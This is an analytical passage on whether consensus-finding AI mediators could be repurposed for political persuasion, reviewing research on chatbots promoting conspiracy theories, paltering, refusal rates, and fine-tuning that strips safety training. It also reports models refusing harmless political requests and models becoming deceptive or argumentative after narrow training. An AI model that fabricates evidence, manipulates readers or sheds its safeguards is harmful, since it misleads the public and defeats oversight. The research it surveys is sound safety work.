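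A consensus model works from participants' written opinions. These are less useful to a campaign, because persuasion often depends on telling people things they don't know. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites converging evidence that AI changes attitudes largely by filling conversations with factual claims. Five short opinions about housing won't contain many such claims, so a persuader would have to find facts elsewhere.

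The personalised reward model could keep its inputs, but it would have to predict how much a statement would change a person's view rather than how much the person would agree with it. The retrained model might also inherit the original's weaknesses. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and they suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. A campaign that conceals its purpose could hardly do this, because it would have to show its targets what it was predicting about them.

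The aggregation rule is unnecessary if each reader gets a separate message. A campaign that sends everyone the same leaflet would still need one, but the rule would combine predicted changes in belief, and only for the people the campaign hoped to win over.

### Why the new data would be harder to collect

The Habermas Machine experiments recorded people's positions before deliberation and again only after the whole session. By then, participants had discussed three questions, reading several statements on each and criticising one of them. Their answers therefore show that opinions changed, but can't be used to tell which statement was responsible.

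Ratings of agreement are also easier to collect than measurements of belief change. One participant can rate several statements in a row, but cannot provide several independent measurements of belief change on one question, because the first message alters the starting point for the next. Researchers also cannot observe what that person would have thought without the message, so they have to assign messages at random, include a control group and estimate individual reactions from the behaviour of similar people.

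*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) shows what more suitable data might look like. People in the United States talked with GPT-5, which argued against whichever side of a claim they leaned towards. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the model's messages and again at the end. A control group rated the same sort of claim but discussed an unrelated topic, so the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the drift that comes from answering a question twice.

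The researchers grouped participants by how their ratings changed. About half, 44 people, barely moved, shifting by an average of 4 points. The other 40 shifted by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. Almost nobody shifted by close to the overall average of about 23 points. A personalised model would need to predict from a reader's writing which group they would fall into.

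This much variation also means that comparing messages requires many people. The gap between the two groups alone implies a standard deviation of about 20 points. At that level, detecting a 3-point difference between two messages would take roughly 700 people per message (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). Comparing a consensus model's usual 16 candidates would take over 11,000. A model that learned patterns across many topics and messages could use its data more efficiently, and adjusting for people's initial opinions would also help, but the model would still learn from a much noisier signal than agreement ratings.

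The obvious way to save money is to have language models play the audience. Wei and colleagues did this, as did Cheng and You, who also had 45 people review 149 simulated conversations. The reviewers' judgments indicated that the simulated receiver updated its beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But a plausible simulated reader may still respond differently from the people a campaign wants to reach.

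Moore and colleagues found that ordinary prompted models were poor substitutes for real readers. Another language model scored conversations for human likeness on a 100-point scale. Conversations with real people averaged 80, those with an ordinary prompted model about 65, and those with a simulator that kept an explicit network of related beliefs 81. The choice of simulator also changed which persuaders looked best, so a system trained against a poor simulator might learn to persuade only that simulator.

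Even good data on beliefs might not help a campaign get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* finds that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. In its second study, conversations that people said had taught them more also changed their attitudes more (r = 0.85), but not their behaviour (r = −0.16). One strategy that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition, so a campaign that wanted signatures would need to measure them.

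### Whether a converted model would beat an ordinary chatbot

Instead of retraining a consensus-finding model, a campaign could ask a capable chatbot to argue its case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from November 2025 in which four leading models of the time argued against 6,157 participants' existing positions on two political issues. On average, all four moved participants toward the opposing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect and Grok 4 the smallest, though their margins of error overlap. The researchers left out a human comparison because an earlier generation of models had already outperformed people.

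General-purpose models don't need retraining to argue for one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants were 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on a model's side when it was explicitly steered to argue for a position than when it behaved naturally. The consensus models' generator is far behind current systems, so a campaign would gain little by converting that generator instead of subscribing to a better model.

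The best reply is that good writing is now common, while accurate predictions of how a particular audience will react are scarce. The Habermas Machine's reward model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro mainly because it was trained on people's actual preferences. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) suggests that knowing an audience's beliefs can help a persuader too. It describes a model that learned from estimates of how each message had changed its listener's beliefs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the listener, this model succeeded in 75.0% of 60 scenarios, compared with 38.3% when GPT-5.6 Luna tried to persuade a copy of itself. The trained persuader still moved its listener the wrong way in 15.5% of its turns, down from 36.1% before training.

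However, all those listeners were language models, and the kind of resistance that was hardest to overcome varied between them. A trained model of how an audience's beliefs change may well be valuable, but existing consensus models don't contain one, so the reply proves less about them than it first appears to. They do provide a design for such a model, and what they have learned about how opinions relate to statements may be a useful starting point for training it.

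No published experiment appears to have retrained a consensus model to persuade, so the evidence for the risk comes from studies of its separate parts. Stureborg and colleagues used common ground to argue for one side but didn't measure belief change. Wei and colleagues, and Cheng and You, trained models to change beliefs, but they started from general-purpose models and used simulated audiences. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a small general-purpose model trained on harmless examples of persuasion tried to persuade people more often on other subjects. On conspiracy theories, its rate of attempts rose from 23% to 59%. This suggests that a neutral model can easily become an advocate, but the measure doesn't show whether the attempts succeed.

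A direct test would randomly assign people who oppose a policy to three groups and show each person a message supporting it. The first group would get an ordinary chatbot's first attempt. The second would get whichever of the same chatbot's messages a consensus model's reward model predicted they would agree with most. The third would get whichever one a model trained on human belief changes predicted would change their minds most. If choosing messages by predicted agreement persuaded people as well as choosing them by predicted belief change, campaigns could use existing reward models almost as they are. If neither method persuaded people better than the chatbot's first attempt, there would be little reason to convert a consensus model.

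## Where honesty rules sit, and what happens when the instructions change

A campaign that takes over a consensus model has to get past whatever keeps the model honest, which in DeepMind's two systems is very little. Bakker and colleagues did not train theirs for factual accuracy, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* acknowledges that if the participants are badly informed, the group statement may be too. Tessler and colleagues explain that they deliberately set aside the quality of information in the original design to concentrate on combining opinions fairly.

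The makers relied mostly on safeguards outside the model. They screened the questions in advance, told participants that an algorithm had written the statements, and let them criticise and vote on them. A statement that exaggerated the case for housing subsidies would have faced criticism and votes from five readers, two of them sceptical. For real decisions, the makers recommend a larger process with a balanced set of participants and possibly expert testimony of the kind citizens' assemblies hear.

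Such a process should be good at catching statements that misreport the group's opinions, because each member knows their own. It is probably worse at catching a false statistic that nobody present can check, or a slant that people happen to like. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports that participants in the charity experiments consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, even though it shifted where their money went.

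A campaign would have no special honesty training to remove from a consensus model, but a model built from an ordinary chatbot will have whatever honesty training the chatbot came with.

### Who controls each safeguard

Honesty can depend on the model's training, instructions and objective, the process around it, and the terms on which a company supplies it, and different people control these.

| Where honesty can sit | Example | Who can change it |
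|---|---|---|
| Trained conduct | The model declines to invent evidence | The developer, anyone who has the weights, and customers if the provider lets them fine-tune |
| System prompt | An instruction to use only accurate arguments | Whoever operates the service |
| Objective | Choosing the statement that most of the group will accept | Whoever runs the step that selects the output |
| Surrounding process | Participants criticise and vote on the text | Whoever organises the deliberation |
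| Provider's terms | Rules against harmful uses | The provider, which has to notice a breach before it can act |

A campaign running its own consensus system would control the prompt, the objective and the process from the start. The model's provider would still control the trained conduct and the terms of use. If the campaign ran an open-weight model on its own computers, however, it could also change the trained conduct, and no provider would be monitoring its use.

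The system prompt matters particularly because users rarely see it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to give context for posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced the lean to one component of the prompt that X had given the model. This shows that a few lines of an operator's text can tilt a service presented as explanatory, without any retraining, though it doesn't show that anyone at X intended the lean.

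The training objective could also protect honesty, but in consensus models it doesn't, because a reward model trained on agreement gives a popular falsehood a high score. Tessler and colleagues suggest giving a mediator balanced, vetted information or letting it search the web. These measures would help an operator who wanted accuracy, but an operator with other aims could leave them out.

### Four experiments on promoting false beliefs

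*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the instructions matter. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The chatbot began with the participant's own description, much as a consensus model begins with a written opinion. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three experiments and nearly ten in the fourth. Participants then rated their confidence again.

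An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The study had no control group because earlier studies using the same method had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first two, the system prompt instructed the model to make the most compelling case it could and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. The third experiment's prompt removed that permission and required accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if the fact-checking system scored it below 40 out of 100.

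| Model and instructions | Participants | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

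Training away the safeguards made little difference because they rarely stopped the standard model. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the altered model. The 1.7-point gap between their effects could easily be chance, and the two models were tested on separately recruited groups. For this task, retraining GPT-4o would have gained a campaign almost nothing over writing a prompt.

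Participants were a weak check on the model. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot promoting the theory rated its arguments as stronger than the debunker's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more new information. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. But when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had followed its instructions, the debunkers received somewhat better ratings overall.

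People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, while frequent users were harder to sway. A system with a reputation as a neutral mediator might benefit from the same trust, although the experiments did not test one.

### What the accuracy instruction did

Telling the model to be accurate cut its effectiveness at promoting conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and left its effectiveness at debunking them almost intact. Part of the reduction came from disobedience. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it started laying out facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to disobedience,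 but rough arithmetic with their figures gives disobedience and weaker persuasion about equal weight.

The exact size of the reduction deserves some caution. The researchers label this experiment's results exploratory and did not preregister it separately. Its participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the second experiment, though age did not reliably predict how much people changed their views. A bigger problem is that the new prompt both withdrew permission to invent evidence and added a demand for accuracy, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. It also didn't test the prompt a typical campaign would probably write, an instruction to argue for a policy, with no mention of honesty.

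Even with the accuracy rule, the chatbot raised belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do this because most of its supporting claims were true, with or without the rule. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do it by picking suggestive facts and omitting the context that would explain them.

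An accuracy rule that applies to each claim separately therefore lets a campaign be one-sided. Because there are good arguments for housing subsidies, the rule might barely weaken the housing campaign's messages. The debunking chatbots, which mostly had the facts on their side, lost little persuasiveness when the researchers imposed the rule. Separately, training a model to persuade may make it less accurate.

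### Whether the false beliefs lasted

Afterwards, the researchers told participants in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. Those participants then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and which rebutted the first chatbot's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the first conversation.

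The new beliefs were therefore easy to undo, at least straight away. But the correction came within minutes, and its author knew exactly what the first chatbot had said and why. A correction in politics would rarely have these advantages. If the housing campaign sent private messages to the two holdouts, an opponent would probably not know what needed correcting.

### Four newer models under the same instructions

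The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time on 1,272 people. It used the original prompt, which allowed the models to invent evidence, and the developers' default safety settings.

| Model | How often it argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
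| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. Using it to spread a conspiracy theory would, on average, have reduced people's belief in the theory. The other three models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but they also wrote about twice as much, and the participants came from a different sample. The proportion of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, and Claude was at least as persuasive, so a high rate of false claims doesn't seem to have been necessary.

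Newer models have since replaced all four, but the comparison is still useful because models from the same period behaved so differently under the same prompt. OpenAI had built a capable model that mostly would not do this, so making a model capable did not inevitably lead to the behaviour of the other three.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points. Promotion had much smaller effects. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would share a supportive post by just under 9 points, though neither result was quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no reliable change.

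People may be reluctant to repeat a claim in public if it could embarrass them. If so, a campaign promoting a dubious story would win private sympathy more easily than public advocates. That reluctance may matter less for housing subsidies, which people can support publicly with little risk to their reputation.

### What models refuse to argue for

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), a group that shares several members with Costello's, tested models' willingness to persuade without using human subjects. *It's the Thought that Counts* introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which instructs a model to convince a simulated user of a statement the user firmly rejects. A separate model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, whether or not it works. The 600 statements include harmless facts and opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes.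 The judge agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of messages.

Every model tested in 2025 tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most also did on controversial ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade for 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, yet it refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it much more thoroughly to refuse requests for help with a crime than requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

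After Kowal and colleagues disclosed their findings to Google, the next version of Gemini 2.5 they tested was more than 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics, as they report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). But when Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none of the most harmful ones.

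Those two were far less strict about conspiracy theories and statements that undermined human control of AI, refusing only 15–20% of the time. Near-total refusal on extreme topics is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle claims that are merely false. Gemini 3 Pro's results also depended on how much reasoning the operator allowed before each answer. On the most harmful topics, it attempted persuasion about 90% of the time at the low setting and about 25% at the high one. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings.

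Political propaganda is closer to what a campaign might want. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts based on claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It left out claims that a fact-check had found true, and its prompts did not mention where the claims came from. As of July 2026, Claude models repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse in about 9–13% of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claim at full strength in 44.5% of responses and never made it worse. Mistral's models did one or the other in more than 87%.

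Models complied more often with a plain request for a post than with the prompts that disguised the purpose, so an operator would not have needed any special skill. Newer models were not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Quelle and colleagues also asked the models for posts about harmless political claims, and many of the most resistant models refused those too. Some of the models' apparent resistance to propaganda was therefore a general tendency to refuse political requests. An operator who wanted help with an ordinary, truthful campaign could find such a model frustrating.

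The results also depend heavily on the task. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting fabricated claims. Claude Opus 5, which had been fairly strict about state propaganda, refused 3 of 540 requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13, and the other eight models refused none. The percentages are not comparable with those of Quelle and colleagues, who examined what was left of the claim in the finished post, because this study counted only outright refusals. Still, a campaign might meet resistance on one kind of request and very little on another.

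Even tests meant to measure persuasive skill partly measure willingness to persuade. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their rankings of the models barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Refusals, which the researchers scored as zero, lowered the agreement by about a quarter and occurred mostly on tasks that called for manipulation.

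A low score may therefore mean that a model can persuade but refuses to. This matters when judging a model that someone might later alter, because fine-tuning can remove a refusal much more easily than it can add a missing ability.

Developers could train models to refuse political persuasion altogether. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this, mostly with a small open-weight model, and treats the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the system. Refusing too little can enable manipulation, and refusing too much can block civic and educational uses. The boundary is hard to draw for the housing campaign because its request for a persuasive message about subsidies looks just like one from a councillor drafting a leaflet, and few people would want a model to refuse the councillor.

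### When new instructions are enough

An operator could turn a system built from ordinary chatbots into an advocate for an honest campaign about housing subsidies without retraining any model. Current models generally don't refuse such requests, so a new prompt would be enough to get them to write the messages. The operator would also have to stop choosing messages by the whole group's approval, but that only requires changing the selection step.

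If the campaign wanted to use falsehoods, whether it needed retraining would depend on which model it had. The standard GPT-4o needed none, and neither did three of the four models in Costello and colleagues' last experiment. GPT-5.2 would have been a real obstacle, but the campaign could have switched to a competitor, which is usually simpler than retraining. One company's strict model therefore offers the public limited protection while another company sells a compliant model that writes about as well.

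Retraining becomes more attractive when switching models is impractical. A campaign might need to keep its messages off a company's servers and find that the only good open-weight model it can run refuses the work.

Retraining would also be necessary if the campaign wanted to keep the personalised reward model, the consensus model's most distinctive part. That part predicts who will agree with a statement, and no instruction will make it predict who will change their mind. DeepMind's generative model might not follow new instructions either, since it was fine-tuned only to write group statements from a set of opinions. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it would follow a prompt to argue for one side. A campaign would have little reason to find out, because it could use a current chatbot instead.

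## Why a little fine-tuning can undo trained safety behaviour

A campaign whose open-weight model refuses to help can retrain it, and refusals are among the easiest behaviours to remove. Developers use thousands to millions of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples could undo most of that training.

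The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 requests that the two companies' policies prohibited. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated in the most harmful category to 1.8% of the requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share to 88.8%. For Llama, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safety behaviour. When Qi and colleagues used a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Requests involving fraud and deception or political campaigning were among those consistently more affected than others. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less thoroughly.

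Later models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on harmless examples and measured how many harmful requests the models then answered. The last two columns show results for a common kind of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change and needs fewer computing resources.

| Model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100, restricted | 5,000, restricted |
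|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A hundred harmless examples can therefore do severe damage or none, depending on how someone trains a model on them. Guo and colleagues also trained more intensively than Qi and colleagues had in 2023, which may be why they found larger effects. They describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, but Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen's fell by less than five percentage points.

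### The first few words of a reply

Safety training may be fragile because it mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training start its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. That version could already complete a refusal because the text it had learned from contains many of them, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

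A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The probability of a whole reply to a given request is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{reply})=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots$$

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 90% chance of finishing it. Training that cuts the first number to 0.1% makes the whole answer very unlikely, even though the 90% hasn't changed. If later fine-tuning pushes the first number back up to 50%, the harmful answer returns in full. (These numbers are invented.)

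The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn anything deeper. People who write training examples don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. And if a model always refuses immediately, its trainers never see what it would have written after a worse start, so they never penalise it. When the researchers compared models with and without safety training, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

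Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the model's predictions most at those opening tokens. The safety-trained model's predictions differ most from the examples there, and training makes larger corrections where the error is larger.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from a fix tested by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on harmful examples while penalising changes to the first five tokens of each reply. Llama-2 then answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Google's Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Protecting five tokens should not have helped this much if safety had depended equally on every part of the reply.

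They also trained Llama-2 to recover and refuse after a reply had started badly. This made the model much more robust when a reply went wrong, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety behaviour. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training material can also deepen its effect. It found about three times as much total suppression of unsafe text as with standard training, including well past the opening. So shallow safety is at least partly a result of how developers train models, though fine-tuning can still undo deeper safety training.

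### A small part of the network

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It treats a model's weights as coordinates in a space with billions of dimensions, and argues that safety depends on a small number of directions in that space, so a change along one of them does a lot of damage while a change in most other directions does almost none.

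In a model with seven billion weights and ten sensitive directions, a random change to the weights will on average have only about one 700-millionth of its squared length along those directions. If training on mathematics problems changed the weights at random, it would miss those directions almost entirely.

Springer and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may start out this way, but they show that it need not continue in a straight line. As training proceeds, the shape of the new task can bend its path towards the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, the drift along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift:

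$$\text{damage}\gtrsim\lambda(\gamma t^2)^2=\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

Here t is training time, γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path, and λ measures how sensitive the safety behaviour is. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum damage by 16. The safety behaviour could therefore seem intact for a while and then fail quite suddenly.

The result applies to early training and assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety. It also depends on γ, which may be tiny for some tasks. In experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2024, training on school mathematics raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers only from 1.5% to 3.3%, and none of three harmless tasks raised Gemma's above 3%. The theory explains how unrelated training can damage safety, but people still have to test whether a particular task will do so.

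Guo and colleagues distinguish a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from the later computation that turns this signal into a refusal. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew as it passed through the network, but a stronger signal in favour of answering overtook it. Refusals also became about 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

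To test whether the last layer was responsible for the damage, the researchers copied its activity from the intact model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have had a similar effect wherever in the network the damage began.

Ten examples of refusals brought the models' rate of harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after 5,000 examples. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model to recognise so many kinds of harm from scratch, so the fine-tuned models probably still had that ability. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that harm remains detectable in models' internal activity deep into a harmful reply, even when the activity behind the words themselves shows it poorly.

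Safety behaviour is easy to remove because fine-tuning only has to break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Restoring that link also takes little training, but only someone who wants the model to refuse such requests will do it.

### Whether honesty goes the same way

Refusing and being honest are different behaviours, and fine-tuning seems to affect them differently. Ordinary fine-tuning appears to encourage fabrication more than lying.

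Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and then tested it on questions with no valid answer. Fine-tuning made the model much worse at acknowledging that these questions had no valid answer. Yet a simple classifier could still identify answerable questions from the model's internal activity, and a classifier trained on the original model worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment. About 60 steps of honesty training largely restored the model's honesty. As with refusals, the relevant information was still in the model after fine-tuning but no longer affected its answers.

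The researchers also repaired models by resetting a small set of neurons, the network's basic computing units, and adjusting them to fit the rest. They report recovering about a third of the lost honesty on average. Llama declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, and the repair widened this gap from 14 to 36 points on questions about things that don't exist. On questions with false premises, the gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points, even though the model's overall score rose. The score seems to have risen largely because the model declined more questions of both kinds, which would make it more cautious but not much better at telling them apart.

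Training on facts a model hasn't learned before may be part of the cause. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes research suggesting that this can teach a model to fabricate, because it trains the model to give answers unsupported by what it has already learned. Researchers have tried leaving such examples out or supplying the missing facts alongside them. A campaign that fine-tuned a model on local housing statistics could have this problem even if every statistic was correct.

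Similar fine-tuning did not increase lying under pressure. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same two models that Guo and colleagues used, on a cleaned version of the same everyday instructions. They then counted how often each model's reasoning agreed with its belief but its final answer contradicted that belief. This deception rate fell from 26.9% to 25.7% for Llama and from 21.7% to 18.9% for Qwen. The two teams may have trained the models differently, but this is some evidence that harmless data can destroy refusals without making a model more deceptive.

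Honest behaviour can still fade when later training rewards something else. In simulated trials, Wei and colleagues first showed the persuader model conversations that contained no misaligned strategies, then rewarded it only for changing the juror's belief. The model soon returned to misaligned strategies, although versions that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations still behaved better than those that had not at the same stage. A campaign that began with only honest examples could lose their benefit if it then trained the model on results alone.

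### When bad training spreads

Training a model on data that is harmful only in a narrow way can change its behaviour much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure computer code could behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Hu and colleagues recount that other researchers soon produced the same effect with mistaken medical advice, flawed financial guidance and incorrect mathematics.

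Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on bad answers in one field can also make a model dishonest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on such answers and tested it on MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure. When the model had to provide facts, its honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 after training on mistaken medical advice. Training on insecure code reduced its score on requests for disinformation from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on incorrect mathematics did not lower that score.

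They then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data, as might happen by accident. When the bad advice amounted to 1% of the ordinary data, Qwen's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama's by 8%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding showed no consistent decline at the higher proportions they tried, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

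The evidence on deception is weaker. Hu and colleagues report clear effects in Qwen with 2% bad data, when its deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%. But judging by the published percentages, the test had roughly 180 scenarios, so the rise amounts to about seven more deceptive answers. Llama seemed to need about 30% bad data to show an effect. Its deception rate reached 30.6% at that level but fell to 26.7% at 50%. If the bad data was causing the deception, adding more should not have lowered the rate. The large falls in MASK scores are a better reason for concern than these supposed thresholds.

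Another of their experiments is closer to how consensus models learn. A model played a therapist to simulated users, who rated their satisfaction, and the researchers then trained it on the highest-rated conversations. Some users had biased or harmful aims, such as getting support for a return to heavy drinking. The deception rate was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% when they made up a tenth of the total, and 36.5% when they made up all of it. The first increase is only about five scenarios, but the overall trend is plausible, since the training rewarded whatever pleased the users. DeepMind's consensus models also learned from participants' ratings, though of statements that a whole group would read.

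### A model that starts arguing unasked

Training on persuasion can change a model's behaviour even if every example is harmless. *Emergent Persuasion* tested this with Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers started with an existing collection of 1,294 arguments about 56 uncontroversial claims and removed 280 that used deception, leaving about 1,000 for training.

The researchers tested the model on the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which uses simulated users and an AI judge, but removed the instruction to persuade. For comparison, they also trained a version of the model on replies written in the voice of a stereotypically evil character. The table shows the percentage of statements for which each version tried to persuade the user.

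| Type of statement | Original model | After harmless persuasion data | After "evil" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Harmless persuasion data also raised the rate on matters of taste from 59% to 72%, while the rate on controversial topics barely changed, from 78% to 77%. With about 100 statements of each type, the increase for conspiracy theories is much too large to be due to chance, but the increases of eight and four points could be.

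The original model already argued for most of the controversial statements without being told to. But it tended to acknowledge several points of view, whereas the fine-tuned model more often picked one. For example, when a user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original model called it a matter of preference, while the fine-tuned model argued that fresh juice was better.

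The "emergent" behaviour may have a simple explanation. Each training example paired a claim with an argument, so the model may have learned to respond to any claim by arguing. That would still be a problem for a mediator, because participants make claims all the time.

Changing the model's internal activity without retraining it had little effect on attempts at persuasion. This technique, called steering, involves identifying a pattern of activity associated with a trait and adding it while the model is writing. *Emergent Persuasion* tested patterns for evil, flattery, making things up and persuasion. The first three brought out the expected traits, but none of the four consistently increased attempts at persuasion. The persuasion pattern came from only 36 pairs of examples, so a better one might have worked.

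The study used one model, one set of persuasion data and a single training run, and nobody checked the AI judge's verdicts against human ones. It also measured attempts to persuade rather than success. It is good evidence that harmless persuasion training can make a model take sides, but it can't show how often this would happen with other models or data.

### Whether larger models are safer

Most of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Safety behaviour might be harder to undo in larger models, and their developers have had years to respond to the early findings.

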